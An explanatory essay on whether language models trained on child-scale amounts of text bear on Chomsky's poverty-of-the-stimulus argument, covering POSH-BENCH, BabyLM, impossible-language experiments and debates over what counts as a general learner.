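Chomsky's opponents have the heavier burden of proof. As Pearl points out, one innate constraint specific to language would be enough to make Chomsky's side right, so his opponents have to explain every case without one.

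### From grammar to fitness

Cosmides and Tooby note that Chomsky's argument has the same form as their own argument about facts that no individual can observe in a lifetime. A girl deciding how much to help her brother could follow many rules: always help him, never help him, help whenever he asks, or help when *C* < *rB*, as Hamilton's rule requires. She can't learn from her experience which rule is best for fitness. Cosmides and Tooby take from linguistics the point that a theory of learning fails if the learner's environment lacks the information the theory requires.

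However, the two learners lack evidence in different ways. Adults use their grammar to produce the sentences a child hears, so a learner with the right grammar will predict those sentences better than a learner with the wrong one. This is how Adam's ordinary sentences could help the model with questions it had never encountered.

The effects of helping on fitness emerge over generations. If everything the girl experiences is equally probable whether Hamilton's rule or "always help" is best for fitness, then by Bayes' theorem her experience leaves the odds between the two rules unchanged. A better learning method can extract more from weak evidence, but nothing from irrelevant evidence. A general learner that masters grammar would therefore be evidence against innate linguistic constraints, but it would not show that general learning could discover how much to help a brother.

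Other people are also more useful to a child when she is learning grammar than when she is learning a rule about helping. They speak by the grammatical rules she has to learn, but her relatives have reason to teach her the wrong rule about helping.

A preference for simplicity is also less useful for learning about kin, because "always help your family" is simpler than Hamilton's rule. Simplicity may work well for grammar partly because languages, unlike genetic relatedness, adapt to the people who learn them. Pearl describes models by the linguist Simon Kirby in which each generation learns from the speech of the one before. When that speech is ambiguous, children choose whatever suits their biases, and over time the language comes to fit those biases.

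The girl could still learn something by watching how adults treat their siblings, because the adults' behavior reflects their motives much as their speech reflects their grammar. But as with Buller's girl and the peaches, copying would not explain where the adults' standards came from.

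## Language models trained on as many words as a child hears

Large language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, even though nobody writes grammars for them the way Perfors and colleagues did for their learner. That alone doesn't answer Chomsky's argument, because these models train on far more language than a child hears. Researchers therefore train small models on about as many words as a child hears and test them on the constructions that nativists cite.

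### How much children hear

Estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five vary widely. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026; a different Yang from Legate and Yang) cites three: 15 to 55 million from a 1992 study, 10 to 35 million from a 2017 study that used all-day recordings, and 6 to 60 million from a 2023 study. Some families talk much more than others, and the figure also depends on whether overheard conversation counts. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) mentions the Tsimane of Bolivia, whose small children hear very little speech addressed to them.

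Large models train on far more words than a child hears. The organizers of BabyLM, a yearly competition for models trained on little text, cite Chinchilla, which trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. Newer models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has had roughly a million times as much language as a child who has heard 30 million words.

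### Four rules that children learn

For their test, called POSH-BENCH, Yang and colleagues chose four rules that linguists have long used in arguments from the poverty of the stimulus:

| Rule | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot come out of) | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
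| Reflexives | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

The test divides these into nine subtypes with 500 pairs of sentences each. For each sentence, the researchers calculate the model's perplexity, which is

e<sup>average loss per token</sup>,

where the loss is the −ln *p* of pretraining. The model gets a pair right if the correct sentence has the lower perplexity, so guessing would score 50 percent.

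The training sets contain 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. In the three smaller ones, about three quarters of the words come from transcribed speech, including conversations with children and film subtitles. The rest come from simple written sources such as children's stories. Yang and colleagues trained a small transformer, an LSTM and a five-gram model on these training sets. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. A five-gram model predicts each word from only the four before it.

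The researchers had removed the sentences most informative about questions and reflexives from the sets of up to 50 million words. The percentages of correct choices were as follows:

| Model and training words | Islands | Questions | Reflexives | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 10 million | 68 | 56 | 53 | 78 |
| Transformer, 30 million | 72 | 55 | 58 | 70 |
| Transformer, 50 million | 72 | 54 | 65 | 85 |
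| Transformer, 100 million | 82 | 52 | 73 | 92 |
| LSTM, 10 million | 75 | 53 | 50 | 65 |
| LSTM, 50 million | 83 | 46 | 55 | 64 |
| LSTM, 100 million | 83 | 45 | 76 | 82 |
| Five-gram, 10 million | 58 | 61 | 45 | 77 |
| Five-gram, 50 million | 61 | 57 | 43 | 75 |
| Five-gram, 100 million | 64 | 58 | 43 | 74 |

After training on only 10 million words, the transformers scored significantly above chance on all four rules. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn structure-dependent patterns from indirect evidence alone.

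The five-gram model's scores are a reason for caution. It uses only the previous four words, so it cannot represent a long phrase, yet it did better on questions than any of the transformers and about as well on "wanna" as the transformer trained on 10 million words. Some of the pairs must therefore be partly solvable from familiar word sequences. The transformer's results on islands and reflexives are better evidence, because there it clearly outperformed the five-gram model.

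Even those averages combine very different scores. After 50 million words, the transformer correctly judged 91 percent of island pairs like the one in the table, but only 42 percent of pairs that involved a relative clause, such as "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" With reflexives, it scored 80 percent on sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", but 50 percent when the subject was a longer phrase, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself".

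The rule for yes/no questions, Chomsky's best-known example, gave the worst result. The transformer's score fell slightly as the training set grew, and with 100 million words it was no longer distinguishable from chance. Some networks can learn the rule, however. GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger of these transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79 percent. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored at least 96 percent on each type of question when the researchers asked it which sentence was grammatical.

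### Comparing models with children

Yang and colleagues compare these scores with results from earlier experiments with children. On reflexives, children improved from 57.5 percent correct at about age four to 89 percent at six. The models were still at about 75 percent after 100 million words, which is more than most children have heard by six. On islands with relative clauses, children improved from 55 percent at ages three to four to 92.5 percent at ages four to five.

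Children produced sentences or acted out their meaning with toys, while the models only assigned probabilities, so Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly. For questions, a direct comparison makes the models look better than they are. The younger children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment got just 38 percent of their questions right, and the older ones 80 percent. But children seldom move the wrong auxiliary. The incorrect sentences in POSH-BENCH contain that mistake, and the transformers preferred them in nearly half of the pairs.

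### Taking the evidence away

An ablation study tests whether a learner needs a certain kind of evidence to learn a rule. Researchers remove that evidence from the training text, train a new model from scratch and see whether it learns the rule anyway, which nobody could do with a child. If the model learns the rule, the evidence was not necessary, at least for that model.

For an ablation in POSH-BENCH, a program analyzed the grammar of every sentence. The researchers then deleted every question whose subject contained a relative clause, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", and every sentence in which a word like "herself" followed at least two nouns or pronouns. They deliberately made these rules too broad, to miss as little as possible. In the largest collection, the rules matched 0.22 percent of sentences for questions and 0.067 percent for reflexives. To check, the researchers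 read a thousand of the remaining sentences that might contain evidence about questions and found none that did. In a similar sample for reflexives, they found six that did. For comparison, they made a second version of each training set with examples put back at the natural rate.

Removing the decisive sentences made little consistent difference. When trained on 50 million words, the transformers averaged 69 percent without those sentences and 67 percent with them. For reflexives in sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", they scored 80 percent without and 83 percent with, so they had learned most of what they knew about reflexives from other sentences. For questions, they scored about 54 percent in both cases. This result is very little evidence about whether decisive questions are needed, because the models hadn't learned the rule either way.

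A more convincing ablation concerns a rare pattern in English. "A" normally goes with a singular noun, but people also say "a beautiful five days". Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied this pattern in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as a good example of the method. They trained transformers on a human-scale amount of text, then removed the sentences that contained the pattern and trained new models on the rest. The new models still learned the pattern better than scrambled versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald altered the training text in other ways to find out why, and the results suggested that the models had generalized from related, more common phrases, such as "a few days".

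This is an example of indirect positive evidence, like the Bayesian model that learned about questions from ordinary sentences. It weakens any argument that children could not have learned a construction simply because they never hear it. It doesn't show that every rare construction has a more common, related one that children can learn from.

### Parasitic gaps and two ways of scoring

In 2024, Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy concluded that networks can learn how English question words work, including islands, without innate knowledge of grammar. Lan, Chemla and Katzir replied in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, where they tested two rarer constructions.

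In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" belongs after "with", where there is now a gap. A gap inside the subject of a clause is normally impossible, so "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical. Removing "you" leaves a second gap, after "annoy", and makes the sentence grammatical. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" means that John's talking to the person will annoy them. Linguists call the gap inside the subject parasitic. A second gap is also needed in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", which becomes ungrammatical if "you" is added after "annoy". This is called across-the-board movement, because "who" has to leave a gap in both of the phrases joined by "and".

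Lan and colleagues generated several thousand sets of sentences for each construction and ran them through seven models. Assuming that a child hears about 11 million words a year, they equated the smallest training set with 10 months of experience, a Wikipedia collection with 8 years, GPT-2's training set with 730 years and GPT-3's with more than 10,000 years.

Their first scoring method counted how often a model gave the correct next word a higher probability than the wrong one. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", for example, "soon" should be more probable than "you". GPT-3 scored 41 percent on the parasitic-gap sentences and 72 percent on the across-the-board ones. No other model scored above 18 percent on the first type or 30 percent on the second. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so these models usually gave the wrong word the higher probability.

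The trouble is that "you" is a very common word after "annoy", whatever came before it. A model might understand that "who" calls for a gap and still find "you" more likely. So the second way of scoring asks whether "who" shifts the model's preference in the right direction. Let

Δ = ln(*p*(soon) / *p*(you)).

The researchers calculate Δ after a beginning with "who" and again after a matching beginning without it, "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy". The model passes this second test if Δ is higher with "who". Suppose the probabilities with "who" are 0.02 for "soon" and 0.10 for "you", and without it they are 0.005 and 0.20. The model fails the first test, because 0.02 is less than 0.10. It passes the second, because Δ is −1.6 with "who" and −3.7 without it.

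Neither verdict is obviously right. The first test can fail a model for a tendency that has nothing to do with gaps. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass the second merely by associating "who" with "soon" anywhere in a sentence. Nearly all the models did better on the second test, but only the two with the most training data scored convincingly high. The transformer trained on 8 years' worth of Wikipedia passed in 14 percent of the parasitic-gap cases and 57 percent of the across-the-board cases.

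To test whether the transformer was just a bad learner, Lan and colleagues added 200 simple examples of the two constructions to the Wikipedia text and trained it again. Its scores on the second test rose to 66 and 97 percent, but on the first test they were still only 5 and 36 percent. The researchers tentatively conclude that the original text contained too little evidence, which supports Chomsky's argument.

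The experiment can also be read the other way. A Wikipedia collection of that size has about 3.3 million sentences, so the 200 added examples made up roughly one sentence in 16,500. At that rate, a child who hears 5,000 utterances a day would hear one such example about every three days. If children do hear them that often, the stimulus may not be so poor. Wikipedia is a doubtful guide to how often they do. But the added sentences looked a lot like the test sentences (the sample ones all begin "I know who John"), and the result comes from a single training run.

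The choice of scoring method also affects the results on islands. In POSH-BENCH, transformers trained on 50 million words scored 84 percent on islands that begin with "whether" and 91 percent on islands like "after seeing Jack". But Yang and colleagues report that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to acquire either type when Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues (2025) tested them under stricter criteria. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which examined the internal workings of such models as well as their probabilities, falls between these two results. It reports that models may use one shared representation for gaps in common and rare constructions, but that they rely on far more input than children do.

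Another complaint is that choosing between two sentences is too easy a test, because people can say whether a single sentence is grammatical without seeing an alternative. But the probability a model assigns to a single sentence depends heavily on what the sentence is about, and comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of that effect.

### The BabyLM competition

POSH-BENCH mostly used standard designs. BabyLM, which began in 2023, invites researchers to invent better ones. Its two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words of training text. Much of the scoring uses BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that covers common features of English grammar, such as subject-verb agreement.

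The best BLiMP scores Bazin and colleagues found were 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Both came from GPT-BERT, which won in 2024 and is trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. Individual people agree with BLiMP's official answers a little under 90 percent of the time, and the majority vote of several people agrees 96 percent of the time. So a general learner can pick up most of the ordinary grammar in BLiMP from text with about as many words as a child hears.

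GPT-BERT achieved that result with training text that was only about 19 percent transcribed speech. Much of the rest was educational web pages and text written by other models. The early competitions also set no limit on how many times a model could go through the text, on the grounds that people remember what they have heard. The rules now allow ten passes, but ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of training, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

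Progress since then has been modest. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report on 32 models. In the 100-million-word track, the winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 of a GPT-BERT model that the organizers had trained for comparison. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat the organizers' models by 58.3 to 57.3. Its training method hid the words that the model was worst at predicting. The most popular approach was to order the training text, for example from easy to hard, but changing the network's design or what it had to predict worked better.

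Some of the 2026 entries improved efficiency. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model with about a tenth as many weights as the organizers' GPT-2 model. After training on 10 million words, it scored 71 percent on BLiMP, against 65 percent for the GPT-2 model. That is well below the 81 percent from 2024, when the number of passes through the training text was unlimited. In the 100-million-word track, the larger model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests. *Qwenfant* (2026) led a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese at the time of its submission, 11 points above the baseline, but a large language model had summarized and translated its training text, which is help that children don't get.

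Several results suggest that these models learn differently from children, and not just more slowly. A second model from *Relational Attention* learned words in an order that had no reliable relation to the order in which children learn them, and for the GPT-2 baseline the relation was slightly negative. Bazin and colleagues also point to an experiment in which models trained on conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia, with 4.3 million words in each case. They argue that realistic input should make a difference if the models learned as children do.

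POSH-BENCH is a partial exception. Transformers trained on 50 million words of the child-oriented text averaged 69 percent, against 62 percent for those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. But the whole difference comes from the rule for "wanna", a word that hardly ever appears in an encyclopedia. On the other three rules together, the Wikipedia models did slightly better.

### A camera on one child's head

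Text leaves out most of what a child experiences. When a parent says "ball", there is often a ball in view. Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) used this kind of information in a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Their data were recordings from a camera that one child wore on and off for about a year and a half, along with the speech the child heard.

One network turned each image into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when an image and an utterance had occurred together. After many examples, the list for "ball" came to resemble the lists for pictures of balls. The researchers tested the system much as psychologists test small children. They gave it a word and several new images, and took the image whose list was most similar to the word's as its answer. The system did about as well as CLIP, an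 image model trained on far more data, although it had more trouble with things that vary a lot in appearance, such as toys.

This shows that one child's experience contains enough information for a general method to learn what some common words refer to. It doesn't bear directly on the rules for islands and reflexives, which aren't visible. Blind children learn language without this visual information, so sight can't explain children's grammar.

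### What could explain children's speed

More words alone would probably not close the gap. Training on 100 million words instead of 10 million raised GPT-BERT's score on BLiMP by only five points, and the extra text didn't help the transformers on the question rule. Children do better with fewer words, and it is still unclear why.

A nativist would say that they start with knowledge of grammar. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this by building extra biases into transformers trained on 10 million words. In one version, the model first practiced on strings of matching brackets, which have phrases inside phrases but no words. In another, a program that analyzes grammar marked which words belong together, and training steered the model's attention accordingly. A third version imitated a young child's short memory by lowering the attention score of each earlier word by

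0.6<sup>*t*</sup> × distance,

where *t* counts the passes through the text. The penalty for each word of distance is 0.6 when *t* is 1 and only about 0.006 when *t* is 10, so the model's effective memory grows as it learns.

On broad tests such as BLiMP, the model given help with grammar did best, followed by those with the growing memory. On POSH-BENCH the gains were smaller and less consistent. Help with grammar improved scores on questions and reflexives, and brackets combined with a growing memory improved scores on islands. No version reliably did as well as children.

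These results don't fully support either side. Philosophers and psychologists who say that language models have refuted Chomsky can cite the models' success on Misra and Mahowald's rare phrase and on much of BLiMP, but not yet success on yes/no questions after training on as many words as a child hears. Nativists can cite that failure, but it shows only what these particular networks cannot do, and Bazin and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove that learners need innate grammar. Even a model that was given the grammatical structure of its training sentences, which is more than Chomsky supposed children have, didn't learn as children do.

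Children may also use information that text does not contain, such as what a speaker is trying to say. When a father asks, "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", a child who knows he is asking whether the dog is hungry, not whether it is barking, has a clue about which "is" he moved. Yang and colleagues cite work in which training transformers on the meanings of sentences made them more likely to generalize by phrase structure.

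## Whether a language model is a general learner

A language model that learns grammar refutes the claim that learning grammar requires innate knowledge of language, but only if the model had no such knowledge at the start. Even then, the result doesn't show that children learn grammar without innate knowledge of language.

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, explain what such a proof requires. Suppose nativists say that children need some advantage *A*, such as an innate preference for phrases, to learn a rule *T*. To show that *A* is unnecessary, researchers need a learner that learns *T* without *A* and has no other advantage over children that could make up for lacking it. The extra text that large models train on is one such advantage. The learner may, however, have disadvantages. For example, a text-only model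 cannot see the dog that a parent is talking about, so learning *T* anyway would be stronger evidence that *A* is unnecessary. A failure would show less, because the disadvantage may have caused it.

It is hard to check that a model lacks *A*. Engineers don't write grammar into a transformer, but they designed attention to link distant words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could amount to a hidden preference for hierarchical structure. Warstadt and Bowman suggest measuring bias by training a learner in many different environments and seeing whether it keeps reaching the same hypothesis.

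### Whether language models refute Chomsky

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Steven Piantadosi argues that large language models are the best available theory of human language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that scientists should judge a theory by its predictions, and that large models make very few grammatical errors. He concludes that linguists should give up assumptions such as innate grammar and a sharp division between syntax and meaning.

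The linguist Roni Katzir disagreed, and *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, restates the objections. Linguists separate what a person's grammar allows from what the person can process. For example, "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but people struggle with it because they run out of working memory. Nothing in a model's design corresponds to this distinction, though the objection is weaker against newer models that write out their reasoning, since these can use extra time. People also know that a likely sentence can be wrong, as in "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", whereas a model provides only probabilities. Finally, a theory of language should explain why children prefer rules about phrases to rules about word order, and Katzir sees nothing in the models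 that would.

These are good reasons not to treat a language model as a theory of the human mind, but they don't undermine the existence proof. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the claim that no statistical learner could ever master grammar without innate help from the claim that children could not do so from the experience they have. Nativists sometimes conflate the two. Large models provide strong evidence against the first claim but little evidence about the second. Ziv and colleagues accept that a model could stand in for some future theory on which children have only weak linguistic biases, but object that nobody has spelled out that theory.

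Carruthers, a nativist, calls large models an existence proof that associative learning alone can produce linguistic ability, but denies that children learn this way. One reason is the quantity of text the models need. Another comes from experiments in which adults watch silent videos of parents talking to toddlers and try to guess a word marked by a beep each time the parent says it. They do better than chance on only a small proportion of the clips. Children seem to learn from these rare clear moments, making a guess and keeping it if it fits the next clear moment, whereas gradient descent makes a tiny adjustment after every example. Carruthers also cites the deaf children brought together in Nicaragua's first school for the deaf. The first pupils pooled their home-made gestures, and later arrivals added grammar, such as verb agreement, that nobody had shown them.

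### Four meanings of "general learner"

Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, argue that the existence proof fails at the start because language models are not general learners. They consider four things the phrase might mean:

| Meaning | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| A learner with no biases | Impossible |
| A learner that could acquire any language | True at best of idealized learners with unlimited training |
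| An ordinary learner that nobody picked for the task | False of language models |
| A learner that handles language like any other subject | Unproven |

Everyone, including Piantadosi, accepts the first verdict. The last one rests on a thought experiment in which a network that is good at language and another that is good at images are joined by a switch that sends each input to the right half. The combined network doesn't process language and images in the same way. Chemla and Nefdt are right that a large model could have such an internal division, but it would come from training, not from the initial design. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue more simply that neural networks count as domain-general in the usual sense because their biases don't restrict them to learning language.

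Chemla and Nefdt's most original argument concerns the third meaning. They say that engineers optimize a model twice. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, but before that, laboratories have tried perhaps millions of models and kept the designs that scored best. Grammar tests serve as the measure of fitness in this selection. When researchers find a construction that models get wrong, such as parasitic gaps, it becomes a target for the next generation. The designs that survive are therefore not a random sample of learners. For a fair test, Chemla and Nefdt would draw learners at random from those with no special bias for language and see whether they learn as children do. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

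An existence proof needs only one general learner that acquires language, however many designs engineers tried before finding it. The history of selection matters only if it put knowledge of language into the design, and there is little room for that. Engineers chose such things as the number of layers and the formula for attention, which contain no information about nouns or clauses, and transformers also work well on images and sound. Selection may well have favored some broader bias that happens to suit language. Chemla and Nefdt therefore have a stronger argument when they say that a learner with human-like biases may take a great deal of effort to find. Such a learner may also have taken a lot of trial and error to evolve, even if the result was fairly general.

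### Training as childhood or as evolution

Chemla and Nefdt compare training to childhood and engineering to evolution, but the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), compare training itself to evolution. In their analogy, the random initial weights supply variation, each adjustment is a small mutation, and the pressure to predict text acts as selection. They estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years to read everything GPT-3 trained on, which is closer to the timescale of evolution than to that of a childhood. If they are right, a trained model corresponds to a newborn child with an innate language faculty, and its success is no argument against such a faculty.

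What a model's success shows depends on which comparison one accepts:

| Training corresponds to | The untrained network corresponds to | What success shows about people |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | A newborn | A child might not need innate knowledge of grammar, if the model had no unfair advantage |
| Evolution | Ancestors without language | A simple process can build a language faculty, which children may then inherit |
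| Both | Ancestors without language | Evolution and experience are enough together, but either could have done most of the work |

The comparison with evolution describes the mechanism of training poorly. Mutations arise without regard to whether they help, and selection works through some members of a population leaving more offspring than others. Gradient descent improves a single network by calculated steps, with feedback at every token, whereas natural selection gets one result from each life. The comparison works better for the quantity of data. A model trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of years may have extracted from it what evolution would otherwise have had to supply. This explanation doesn't apply to models trained on only as many words as a child hears, so only the first row fits them.

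The second row would also suit Cosmides and Tooby, who credit natural selection with exactly this kind of achievement.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's view leads them to predict that a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data. They also expect it to have as much trouble as people do with an invented language that breaks the rules of universal grammar, the innate knowledge that Chomsky attributes to children.

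### Experiments with impossible languages

Early tests of bias used Chomsky's example of yes/no questions. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) describes an experiment that tested networks on "My walrus that will eat can giggle", which becomes a different question depending on whether the first auxiliary or the main-clause auxiliary is moved. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the recurrent networks in that line of work learned a rule based on word order. In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen found that several kinds of network had no bias toward hierarchical rules. But in 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule. A learner's bias therefore depends on what it has to predict as well as on its design.

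A second line of research tests Chomsky's charge that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, rearranged English text in various ways and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five per language. In simplified form, some of the results were:

| Rearrangement | "Our cook washes the old pan carefully" | Perplexity of the model |
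|---|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | Old carefully our pan the washes cook | Highest |
| One fixed random order for each sentence length | Pan our carefully cook the washes old | Next highest |
| Every other word, then the rest | Our washes old carefully cook the pan | Close to English |
| Reversed | Carefully pan old the washes cook our | Close to English |
| Verb ending four words late | Our cook wash the old pan carefully -es | Almost the same as English |

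Unaltered English, or a control very similar to it, always had the lowest perplexity. The late verb endings were especially interesting because their position depended on counting words, which linguists often say no human grammar does. The models learned this rule, but they predicted the ending less confidently than when it came right after the verb. Kallini and colleagues also swapped internal activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects to find where each model represented number. All the models used much the same method, but the one trained on normal endings learned it sooner.

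Kallini and colleagues suspect that these results reflect a bias toward information locality, meaning that the models learn most easily when words that help predict each other are close together. This fits the table well, because reversing a sentence doesn't change the distance between any two words, while shuffling moves many neighboring words apart.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. The hardest one had no word order to learn, and the next hardest was in effect a different random language for each sentence length. They argue that any learner would find these two difficult, so the failures on them are uninformative, and that the models' success on the others shows they lack human biases.

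They are right about the random order. Seven words have 5,040 possible orders, so shuffling them at random can add up to ln 5,040, or about 8.5 nats, to the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve on the sentence. But a reader who knew the rule for a fixed order could undo it, so an ideal predictor would have the same total loss as on English. GPT-2's higher perplexity on the fixed order must therefore come from its own biases, though a bias toward simple, local patterns would be enough to explain it.

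*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025), by some of Katzir's co-authors, casts doubt on even this much. The researchers trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six rearrangements of each. The real language was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (*p* = 0.892). It was easier in eight of nine cases when the researchers swapped neighboring words, but in only two of nine each when they reversed whole sentences or exchanged only the first and third tokens. Russian and Italian were harder than every rearranged version of the other seven languages. The overall score depends heavily on which rearrangements are included, and Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their different way of dividing text into tokens, or their training settings, could have affected the results. But a bias that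 disappears when the settings change only weakly supports a theory of why languages are as they are.

There is little evidence about what people can learn. Chemla and Nefdt describe a study of Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages, who tried to learn an invented language with "impossible" rules. Neither Christopher nor the comparison group could learn the rules that ignored phrase structure. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that in a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) stresses that in such experiments a brain network involving Broca's area, which is important for grammar, responds differently to impossible rules. People may be able to learn such rules as puzzles without learning them as language.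 If so, a model's success with them is not obviously different from a person's.

### A better model of people or a better existence proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out a tension in using language models against nativism. Researchers who use models to study people hope to find that models prefer human-like languages. But an existence proof needs a learner without the biases that nativists attribute to children, so every human-like preference raises the suspicion that the model had such biases from the start. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes refining model designs step by step until they separate possible languages from impossible ones more sharply. This could produce excellent models of human learners, but it is also the kind of selection that Chemla and Nefdt warn about.

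Nativists face the same tension in reverse. If language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, they are poor models of children, but then it is hard to argue that they owe their grammar to a hidden linguistic bias. Emmanuel Chemla co-wrote both the paper arguing that selection has tailored models to language and the paper finding that GPT-2 has no systematic preference for human languages. The two claims are compatible if the tailoring was too general for these tests to detect, but tailoring that general would not be the innate grammar Chomsky proposed.

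Futrell and Mahowald respond that a bias can suit language without being specific to it. Information locality is useful for many kinds of data, since nearby parts of pictures and music also tend to be related. A learner with this bias can be somewhat human-like and still count against the claim that the necessary bias is specific to language. This response is right in principle, but its strength depends on how much grammar such general biases can explain, and they don't yet explain how children master yes/no questions after hearing so few words.

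### Moderate empiricism

In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Buckner (2023) argues that deep learning makes it substantially more plausible that people and many animals reason without innate concepts. Buckner's "origin empiricism" is the view that ideas come from experience, but faculties such as memory, imagination and attention may be innate. Buckner finds this view in John Locke, whose "blank slate" had innate faculties but no innate ideas. Buckner treats generality as a matter of degree, with a frog's circuit for flicking its tongue at flies near the specialized end and a memory that can store anything near the general end.

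The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis roughly accept this division between the two camps and side with the nativists. Buckner reports that their list of likely innate concepts or special learning systems includes objects, number, tools, predators, disease, sex, kinship and status. Buckner hopes to settle such disagreements by building some systems with innate concepts and others with only general faculties, and seeing which become more like people. The experiments that gave transformers help with grammar were a small-scale comparison of this kind, and the help brought only modest and uneven gains.

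But a debate about concepts would not settle every item on that list, since knowing what a sibling is does not explain the aversion to incest. Buckner's empiricism can include such motives, because it allows for innate biological needs and reflexes. Carruthers counts fear, hunger, disgust and the mating drive as separate innate learning systems, and therefore calls nativism "massively true" of the human mind. Buckner could accept most of these systems and still be an empiricist.

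## Learning from the world and learning from human text

A language model can explain that a rustle in the grass may be a snake, that a man who takes his side of a bargain without paying has cheated, and that brothers and sisters do not marry. It learned this from text by people who already feared snakes, resented cheats and felt an aversion to incest. A defender of Cosmides and Tooby can therefore accept that the untrained network knew nothing and still deny that its success refutes them:

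1. A language model learns from text that people wrote.
2. What people write reflects concepts and motives that natural selection gave them.
3. A learner that copies a solution does not have to discover it.
4. So a model's competence does not show that a general learner could discover these solutions without evolved minds to copy.

Chemla and Nefdt looked for hidden help in the network's design. In this argument, the help is in the data, so the argument applies even to a network with no bias toward language.

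The second step is truer of some subjects than others. Natural selection may have given people a fear of snakes, but people had to discover the periodic table. A model that learns chemistry from textbooks is learning what people discovered, which supports Cosmides and Tooby's argument only if people needed specialized mechanisms to discover it.

### Sutton, Karpathy and Gopnik on imitation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025) that language models mimic people but lack the model of the world that people have. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He thinks an agent should learn by acting, seeing what follows and adjusting, whereas a language model learns from examples of what a person did in some situation.

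Sutton also said that a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say. Patel suggested that its goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't change them.

The contrast between predicting people and predicting the world is too sharp. Text also records what happened, as in match reports, laboratory notes and the error messages of computer programs. If a web page shows a program followed by its output, a network that predicts the output well has predicted what the program does, rather than what a person chose to write. Sutton's point about goals is true of pretraining, but developers add rewards afterwards. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics a special case because the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

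Sutton disagrees with Cosmides and Tooby, though. He thinks general methods of learning and search have "totally won" in AI, and wants machines to rely on them more. But he calls the reward "arbitrary". It is winning for a chess program, perhaps nuts for a squirrel, and pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals in general. Sutton's ideal learner would still need something to supply its reward, as natural selection did for animals.

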